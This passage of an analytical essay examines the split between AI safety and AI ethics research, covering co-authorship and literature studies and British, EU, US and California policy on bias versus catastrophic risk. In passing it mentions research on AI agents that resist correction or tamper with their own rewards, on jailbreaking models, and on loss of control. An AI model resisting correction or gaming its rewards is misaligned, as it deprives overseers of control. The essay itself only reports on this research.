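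A better test would be to compare the United States with countries that did not make these cuts, since their governments also heard the warnings about extinction and their universities also study bias. If research on bias lost money in Canada and Germany too, the American cuts could not be the whole explanation. If it lost money only in the United States, the warnings would be an unlikely cause. Private funding already suggests that the warnings were not the cause, because ten American foundations made their $500 million pledge six months after the cuts began, while money for AI safety was growing faster than ever.

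## Do the two research communities work apart, and what does that cost?

If people who study biased software never meet people who study loss of control over AI, each group may repeat the other's work or miss dangers that concern both.

### Who writes papers with whom?

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences. Nine were general conferences on AI or language processing, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security.

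They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". When tested on papers they had sorted by hand, this filter let in many irrelevant papers, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model to check titles and abstracts and reject papers that were not mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

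Roytburg and Miller classified papers with only safety terms as pure safety (2,874 papers), those with only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609). They labelled authors the same way, using the terms in all of each author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together.

Here, 83.1% of links joined two people from the same field. This share measures homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with each other, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. If two groups of similar size chose partners at random, only about half of collaborations would stay within a group.

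Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Most of these chains ran through a small number of well-connected people. To see how much of this concentration was due to the division between the fields, they repeated the calculation with the researchers' field labels shuffled at random.

| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
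|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, although the detailed results are for authors, not papers. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about the division. Prolific authors connect everyone in a network like this, so the share is nearly as high when the field labels are assigned at random.

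The difference in the last row is better evidence of separation, but ethics researchers were also poorly connected to each other. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were linked within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be linked that closely to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. This looks more like one fairly connected field and another scattered across many small groups than like two closed camps.

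### Does the labelling create the division?

The labels depend partly on vocabulary. The safety list includes "truthfulness" and "explainability", while the ethics list includes "misinformation" and "algorithmic audit", so two papers about much the same problem can get different labels because their authors learned different terms. The lists could also overstate the overlap between the fields, because the safety list contains ordinary words such as "testing", which could cause a paper about bias to be labeled as mixed.

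More seriously, joint papers help determine their authors' labels. Suppose a fairness researcher writes one paper about bias and two with a safety researcher about jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). If each paper has the same number of matching terms, two-thirds of her terms come from the safety list. Sorting authors by the list that supplies most of their terms would label her a safety researcher and count both joint papers as collaboration within safety. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled labels no longer depend on the joint papers.

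Under the published rules, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot be coauthors. Their joint paper would contain at least one term from the lists, and that term would make at least one of them a mixed author. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100%, so the reported 83.1% must include mixed authors, presumably assigned to whichever field supplied most of their terms.

Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, which is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's statement that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field. But the 51% probably overstates how many researchers work on both fields, because a single stray term is enough to make an author mixed, and people who publish a lot are more likely to use one.

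Leaving out the 16,126 authors with only one paper was reasonable because their only links are to that paper's co-authors, so including them would have made both fields look more closed. But leaving them out also removes many students and newcomers, who could show whether younger researchers work across the two fields more.

A more important limitation is that Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints (papers released before peer review), partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Safety researchers at company labs often publish only preprints or blog posts, so the study may be missing some of the people furthest from the ethics community. Including their work could well widen the measured gap between the two communities.

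### Do the two fields discuss each other's work?

People can learn from a field without writing papers with anyone in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for this kind of contact in 3,555 papers, which they sorted by source instead of by keyword. They counted everything from the two main AI ethics conferences as ethics. The safety papers, which included preprints, came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

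A language model scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By this measure, 95.4% of papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 discussed and combined them, and 32 mainly attacked the other field's position. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

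The public quarrel hardly appears in this literature, where 32 papers, fewer than 1%, were confrontational. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of them, which fits Häggström's impression that most complaints come from the ethics side.

The 95.4% is weaker evidence of hostility or neglect than it may seem. Someone writing about how a robot can explore a building safely has little reason to discuss racism in lending. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether researchers refused or had nothing relevant to say.

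The scoring was also difficult. The researchers' scores first agreed with the model's at only 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

### Has either field shrunk?

The 2026 version of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports a combined total of 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020, 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. Its 2025 figure of 1,275 omits that year's papers from two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so it isn't evidence of a decline.

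These totals don't show each field's growth separately, though the two produced almost equal numbers of papers over the whole period. With growth this fast, one field's share of the papers could fall sharply while its output rose. If ethics had fallen from half of the papers in 2020 to a third in 2024, its output would have risen from about 255 papers to 624. A critic could argue that ethics would have grown faster without competition from the other field. Much of the growth came from the conferences themselves getting bigger.

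The separation between the fields also matters to the argument about talent. If researchers rarely move between them, few can be leaving work on bias to study extinction, so the displacement rate for established researchers is probably low. The rate for students is harder to judge, because they choose a field before they have published any papers that would appear in a co-authorship network.

### How much safety research is about catastrophe?

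An increase in safety papers would not necessarily mean more work on catastrophic risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that much of the research concerned practical faults in current systems. They searched two databases for work on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They finished the search in November 2023.

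They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as when an object-recognition program fails because a photograph is blurred. A lack of monitoring was second, and included privacy violations and systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about existential risk, along with mathematical work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

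Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs with the older engineering traditions that made aircraft and nuclear plants safer. They worry that tying AI safety to extinction risk drives away researchers who have other reasons for working on it, and makes people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general.

Their review is good evidence that not every safety paper is about the distant future. But the result depends partly on the search. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and many people who use it may not think of themselves as part of the AI safety community. The review also left out most preprints and online forums such as LessWrong, where people concerned about loss of control publish a lot of their work. It therefore shows how broad the subject is, but it doesn't show how people who fear a catastrophe spend their time.

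Practical work on current systems does not automatically help the people ethics researchers worry about. A program that can recognise faces in blurred photographs is more robust, but the police could use it for the surveillance that an ethicist wants to stop.

### What else decides which risks get studied?

Some present harms get far less attention than others. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) examined two that they consider overlooked: addiction to AI systems and deskilling, the loss of an ability after handing the work to AI. They cite a study in which doctors became worse at examining patients' bowels after getting used to AI assistance.

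A search of the technical documents that seven leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, published about their models between 2022 and 2025 found that discrimination and hate speech were a main concern throughout. Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons became more prominent in the last two years of that period, but did not replace discrimination and hate speech. The documents paid little attention to users' mental health or their ability to think for themselves.

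The pattern was similar at the leading AI conferences. More than 2,000 papers in 2025 were about safety, broadly defined to include fairness, and the most common subjects were false information and discrimination. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers were about cognitive or mental health, and the researchers found none about deskilling.

Fear of extinction doesn't easily explain this, because hate speech and deskilling are both present harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five other causes:

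- **Regulation:** Companies can face fines or lose access to a market if their products discriminate or produce illegal content.
- **Commercial incentives:** Customers want accurate and inoffensive answers, but a company loses business if it encourages people to use its product less.
- **Visibility:** A slur appears in a single answer, while a skill may take months to fade.
- **Easy progress:** Researchers under pressure to publish prefer problems with ready-made data and tests.
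- **Industry influence:** Companies have most of the money, computing power and talent, so academics tend to follow their priorities.

Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that this list rests heavily on their own perceptions. The explanation about regulation could soon be tested, because in 2026 China announced rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, including limits on usage time. If regulation drives priorities, Chinese developers should start writing more about dependence than American ones do.

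The counts are approximate because the researchers could not check thousands of conference papers by hand. Their published keywords for mental health also omit "sycophancy", a model's tendency to flatter users, which can encourage dependence, so the count of ten for mental health may be too low. The results show that a present harm can be neglected for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. They can't show whether research on loss of control takes effort from other subjects, because the researchers didn't count it.

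### What does working apart cost?

The clearest danger is that a safeguard against one harm makes another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a mathematical proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A safety team that never consults anyone in ethics could introduce such a problem without noticing.

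None of the 59 papers that combined the two fields' concerns dealt with robustness against attack, while about a fifth of the papers that stayed within one field did. The fields overlap mostly on questions about values, such as whose preferences an AI model should follow.

The division also leads researchers to duplicate work. Researchers in both fields have found that popular tests of AI models often fail to measure what they are supposed to, but the two groups usually publish these criticisms separately. Some subjects also get little attention from either field. Of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the concerns of both, only six discussed whether many AI systems that are safe individually might be dangerous together.

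These examples make it plausible that separation wastes research or harms people, but neither of the two large studies measures how much. Separation also has advantages. A lawyer who investigates unfair benefit decisions and a mathematician who studies reward tampering may each achieve more by concentrating on their own subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that a forced merger could weaken independent lines of research, so they propose that the communities work together on particular problems without merging.

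Roytburg and Miller suggest a test that would require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat different groups fairly at the same time. This would help expose conflicts between safeguards, as long as the model had to pass both parts. If the two scores were averaged, a developer could make up for unfairness by improving security.

They also want some conference tracks and workshops to require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. This seems less promising, because authors could meet the requirement by writing half a paper each. Even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference published their study, tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. Large funders' separate rules also make joint projects harder.

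### Can people agree on a policy but not on the reasons?

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two communities cooperate on policy through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who disagree about principles support a particular measure, each for their own reasons, and leave the deeper argument unresolved. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries supported despite having very different philosophies.

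Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas suggest four areas where it might work:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- protection against AI-generated disinformation;
- limits on technology that manipulates people's behaviour or beliefs.

In the last case, one person may want to protect consumers from manipulation today, while another may fear that a future government could use the technology to make its values permanent. Both can support the same restrictions without agreeing on how likely the second danger is.

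Stix and Maas assume that a united community has more influence on policymakers than a divided one, and cite three historical cases in support. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed missile defences helped make possible the 1972 treaty that limited them. By contrast, a bitter public dispute among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 may have reduced that field's political influence. Three selected cases can't establish a general rule, though, and the missile treaty also needed two governments that saw an advantage in signing it.

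An agreement of this kind can break down when circumstances change. Suppose two groups campaign together against autonomous weapons without ever discussing their reasons. One objects because the weapons kill civilians by mistake, the other because they could start a war nobody intended. If a new weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, the first group may drop its objection while the second keeps campaigning, and neither would have expected the split.

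The agreement may also be too vague. Almost everyone can support "responsible AI development", but that phrase doesn't specify which tests a company should run. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because people stop debating their differences and still get no usable policy. They recommend agreeing on something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Even a good, specific policy can have a downside if agreeing on it early ends a discussion that would have produced a better policy.

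Publishing AI models is probably the hardest area for agreement, because supporters of open models disagree with people who fear misuse. The two sides might agree, without stating their reasons, to delay publication until outsiders have tested a model. But if the tests find a serious danger, they still have to decide whether to release it. They want opposite things at that point, so leaving their reasons unstated no longer helps.

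## How have governments used the distinction?

A government that opens an AI institute or writes an AI law has to decide which risks to cover, and a risk it leaves out may get no staff, tests or deadlines. These decisions can be used to check the argument about legislative time.

Between 2023 and 2025, Britain, the European Union and the US federal government removed bias from their AI priorities or ranked it lower. Concern about catastrophe displaced bias only if officials did so to make room for catastrophic risk, or because catastrophic risk made bias look unimportant. They might instead have wanted to save companies money, or have disliked the subject for political reasons.

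### Britain's institute drops bias

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) addresses risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". Most of the summit's roundtables on risk concerned misuse and loss of control, and the organisers left bias and job losses largely to others.

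Time spent on loss of control at the two-day summit left less time for other topics. But Britain called the summit because it was worried about the most advanced models. Without that worry, there would probably have been no summit, and work on bias would have gained nothing.

The AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched at the same time, had a broader remit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, its work covered crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safeguards worked.

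On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. These included chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual abuse images of children.

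The government's explanations aren't very consistent. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". A spokesperson for his department said bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*. The spokesperson's claim may be true of the institute's daily work, but it is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description.

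Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through work on "assurance", which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. He also warned that future dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so the new name did not mean the institute would ignore loss of control.

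The competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in October 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million, 250 times as much. The competition was not the government's only effort against discrimination, since British regulators also deal with it. But it was a poor substitute for a well-funded institute with access to the newest models.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias, and that it was unclear who would now deal with it. He pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Birtwistle thought neglecting such problems could turn the public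 against AI.

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected to the idea of choosing between security and transparency, which Andrew Dudfield, its head of AI, called "mutually reinforcing". He feared that if the government stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, the biggest internet platforms would make those decisions alone.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a different complaint and did not mention bias. She welcomed the possibility that the government's renamed institute would examine military uses of AI, where an adversary might extract sensitive data from a model. But she feared that superficial tests would make unsafe systems appear safe, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. The press release announcing the new name had also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the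 renamed institute evaluates. People who worry about catastrophe could easily share her objection.

The British case partly supports the distraction argument. The government contrasted bias with "the most serious risks", and critics say that talk of extinction makes other harms look trivial in this way. But the institute also got a new team to work on fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms, like bias. The government was separating security from fairness, and catastrophic risk happened to be on the security side.

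Politics probably mattered as well. The government wanted AI to speed up economic growth, and in the same week Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Ministers may also have grouped bias with freedom of speech to avoid an argument with the new American administration, though they did not say so.

It is also unclear how much work on bias the institute stopped. It continued to study some everyday effects of AI. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that about a third of the people it surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. If bias was never a priority for the institute, the change mostly withdrew a promise of future work. Critics can still fairly complain that ministers left bias out of most of the 2023 summit, said the institute would cover it, and then in 2025 told the institute to leave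 it to others.

### How does the EU sort systemic risks?

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread widely as other companies build products on the model.

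A Code of Practice turns this definition into specific tasks. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, with contributions from about 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can more easily show that they comply with the Act.

The first draft, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act* that effort spent on these would probably leave risks with better recent evidence "under-resourced". This applies the distraction argument to the people in a company who must comply with the law.

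The dispute became much angrier in March 2025, when the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named only four risks that every provider would have to assess. According to Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, the draft had moved discrimination to an optional list. Two of them took part in the drafting, and the third, Laura Caroli, had helped write the AI Act. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, followed on 10 July.

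| Subject | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every provider must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four |
| Discrimination, privacy, child abuse images, environment, democracy | "Other types of risks for potential consideration" | Examples that providers must draw on when listing possible systemic risks |
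| Risks added to the examples | – | Public mental health, economic security, concentration of power |
| Limits on acceptable risk | Measurable levels required only for the four | Measurable levels for every systemic risk identified, or other criteria where levels don't suit a risk outside the four |

Suppose a company's new model favours male job applicants. Under the third draft, the company had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee a systemic risk that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Under the final text, it has to use discrimination as an example when it lists possible risks, then examine the nature and sources of those risks. It can still conclude that the bias isn't a systemic risk, perhaps because much weaker models have the same fault. It can't remove biological weapons from the list on those grounds, even if the model is bad at biology,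 and must analyse that risk before deciding that it is acceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar description of the final text, in which providers must always assess four risks and look for others. The final text drops the two lists but still gives those four risks a special status, so Torchio and Goodger exaggerate when they say that it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

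### Did the drafters read the law correctly?

The drafters relied mainly on the words "specific to". A small, old model can produce biased answers, so they did not consider bias a danger specific to the most advanced capabilities. They called the risks they had removed serious but thought other rules would deal with them better, citing the AI Act's own rules on particular uses and the EU's laws on data protection, online services and digital markets.

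The most detailed reply comes from the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT points out that the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights, and that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias as an example. It also argues that advanced models make old problems worse because so many other products depend on them. CDT concludes that the drafters should not have required a risk to come from a new capability.

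The drafters have a good case based on the definition's wording. A risk can have a significant impact through reach, but it must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The introductory text helps to interpret the Act, but it can't override the definition. CDT has a better argument that doesn't depend on reach. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If some kinds of bias grow with capability, they could meet the drafters' own test.

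CDT also shows that the other laws leave gaps. Suppose a small firm builds hiring software on a large company's model. The AI Act requires the firm to manage the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own product, but the firm can't retrain the large company's model. The strictest duties for online services apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law on digital markets applies only to companies the Commission has named as gatekeepers, and it doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

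Outside assessors do not solve the problem either. Under the third draft, they had to examine only the risks that a company had chosen to assess, and did not have to check whether it had missed any.

### Who wanted the shorter list?

The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter to the Commission on 25 March 2025. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the politicians explained that systemic risks can result simply from large numbers of people using a model. In CDT's open letter *Civil society’s urgent warning*, organisations and academics supported the politicians and objected in particular to making protection against child abuse images optional.

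The signatories included The Future Society, a think tank that also works on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Torchio and Goodger, who want a later version of the code to cover discrimination more fully, thank experts from the Future of Life Institute for their help. Some of the people most worried about catastrophe therefore sided with the human rights groups.

Companies had a clearer interest in a short list. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the draft defended lighter requirements as a way to stop Europe from missing out on AI innovation. The open letter describes another argument for the draft, that compliance would be easier if the code matched the safety frameworks many companies already used. According to the letter, however, all but one of these frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse images.

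This suggests that earlier attention to catastrophic risks displaced discrimination indirectly, by making rules on those risks easier to adopt than rules on discrimination. Companies had written their frameworks mostly to deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. When the EU looked for rules that companies would accept, those risks were already in the frameworks and discrimination mostly was not. This could happen even if nobody thought discrimination was unimportant.

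But the code could have included both, and an earlier draft did. A fifth compulsory risk would have cost companies more, but biological weapons could have stayed on the list. However, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the companies, was short of staff, so each additional risk would have left less time for the others. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to 200.

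The four compulsory risks also include present harms. People already use AI in cyberattacks, and the third draft's category of harmful manipulation included large-scale fraud and the exploitation of people because of characteristics such as race or sex. The EU asked whether a harm depended on the most advanced models, so harms that are already happening could also qualify.

Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to the final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But he and several colleagues complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency, and that most companies had reportedly seen the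 full text while Parliament had not been consulted. An industry association thought the code still went too far.

Torchio and Goodger expected a review of the code by 2027 at the latest. A change to the rules that were supposed to deal with bias in place of the code may matter more. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It said technical standards were late and companies needed simpler rules. The proposal weakened the drafters' argument that discrimination could safely be left to other parts of the Act, although it had nothing to do with extinction.

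### The United States, from one policy for both to a retreat from both

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The report agreed with experts of the time that AI with human-level general abilities was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, and that the best preparation was to deal with current security, privacy and safety problems and fund some research on longer-term ones.

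This was a reasonable plan for risks that grow out of present faults, and it gave critics of the long-term worry most of what they wanted. It works less well for a danger that doesn't first appear in a smaller form that governments can learn from. A government that only fixed existing problems would not have tested whether a model could help someone make a virus, because in 2016 no model could. The plan also depended on having decades to prepare.

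President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated near-term and long-term risks as separate problems. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their safety tests, and officials had to study how AI might help people make biological weapons. Elsewhere, the order told the housing department to issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the labour department to issue guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring.

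Different departments did this work, and the housing lawyers who wrote about tenant screening would not otherwise have been testing models for knowledge of viruses, so neither task was likely to delay the other. The order is fairly good evidence that a government can act on both kinds of risk. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where a bill needs votes and committee time. But the clearest AI measure that Congress passed in 2025, the Take It Down Act, also dealt with a present harm. It criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

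President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the reporting duty for powerful models along with the instructions on discrimination. The next few months brought further losses for both kinds of work:

- **February:** Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He had come to talk about opportunity.
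- **March:** *Wired* reported that the government's AI Safety Institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from its research partners. It asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.
- **April:** Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group even though nobody intended it to. Many complaints about biased software are of this kind.
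- **June:** The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, like its British counterpart, no longer had "safety" in its name.

U.S. government work on catastrophic AI risk recovered faster than work on bias. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. The plan also called for screening the customers of companies that make DNA to order, and recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guide to managing AI risk. Work on the risk of biological weapons could continue as a national security matter, but work on bias had no comparable justification that the administration accepted.

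Fairness disappeared over this period while catastrophic risk remained, but the administration's stated reasons don't suggest that one displaced the other. It said it objected to regulation and to what it considered left-wing ideology, as it did when it cut research grants. It never said that concern about bias had to give way to concern about extinction, and in February its vice president had been dismissive of AI safety too.

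Some protection against present harms also survived. In April 2025 the White House budget office kept a requirement for federal agencies to test AI that has a major effect on people's rights or access to public services. Child safety had support from both parties, but preventing discrimination no longer did.

### What did companies promise in autumn 2026?

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the agreement covers only machines smarter than people.

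The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the framework has four layers of oversight, with internal and external auditors, and that the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

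An audit could check whether a model discriminates as well as whether it helps people make weapons. The voluntary promises that companies made to President Biden in July 2023 included research on bias and privacy. If the audits cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, present harms will get less attention than they did three years earlier.

The accord came in the same month as Jacob Coxon's resignation and the alarm that followed. It did not take anything from federal work on discrimination, most of which officials had already abandoned in 2025, when the administration also showed little interest in catastrophic risk. A critic could still reasonably complain that the government responded quickly to talk of extinction after spending more than a year dismantling its work on discrimination.

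### California passes two laws in two weeks

California is a better test of whether the two kinds of risk compete for legislative time, because one legislature considered bills on both in the same year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, on 29 September 2025, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, on 13 October. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Feature | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
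| Main harm | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content shown to children |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Companies that run chatbots designed to meet people's social needs |
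| Main duties | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | Have a procedure for users who mention suicide, say that the chatbot is not human, remind children every three hours to take a break |
| Enforcement | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | People who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

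Neither of the two laws prevented the other from passing. Newsom had to decide on more than 900 bills that year, so two AI bills can't have taken up much of the available time. They also had different sponsors. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had been working on catastrophic risk since the year before, while Steve Padilla, a senator from the San Diego area, wrote the chatbot law. Reports of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots made the chatbot bill urgent regardless of anyone's views on superintelligence.

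Two other bills on present harms did not become law, however. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, because he thought it was too broad. AB 1018 stalled in the legislature. It would have given people more protection when software makes important decisions about them, such as whether they get a job or a home. A critic who cares mainly about biased software could therefore say that California passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025 but none on bias.

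Catastrophic risk does not explain those defeats very well. Employers and technology companies opposed both bills, which would have affected far more businesses than SB 53, a law that places most of its duties on a handful of very large developers. Regulators also made progress where legislators did not. On 1 October 2025, new rules from California's Civil Rights Council took effect that apply the state's anti-discrimination laws to hiring software.

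The strongest bills on both kinds of risk failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and stricter bill on catastrophic risk. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless companies could show that the chatbots would not foreseeably cause certain harms. In each case a milder law took the bill's place. Reluctance to burden a major local industry would explain this pattern better than competition between the two kinds of risk would.

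In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied to the largest models without considering whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or made critical decisions, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Richards and colleagues say that only present harms get crowded out, but here concern about ordinary harms from how people use smaller systems gave Newsom a reason to reject a bill on catastrophic risk. It may not have been his main reason, since AI companies and investors had lobbied hard against the bill.

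The federal government could still treat California's two laws differently. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He told them to leave state rules on child safety alone. He made no such exception for rules on catastrophic risk, and he singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism. If Congress passed such a law, California might keep much of SB 243 but lose SB 53, and Colorado might lose its protection against biased software.
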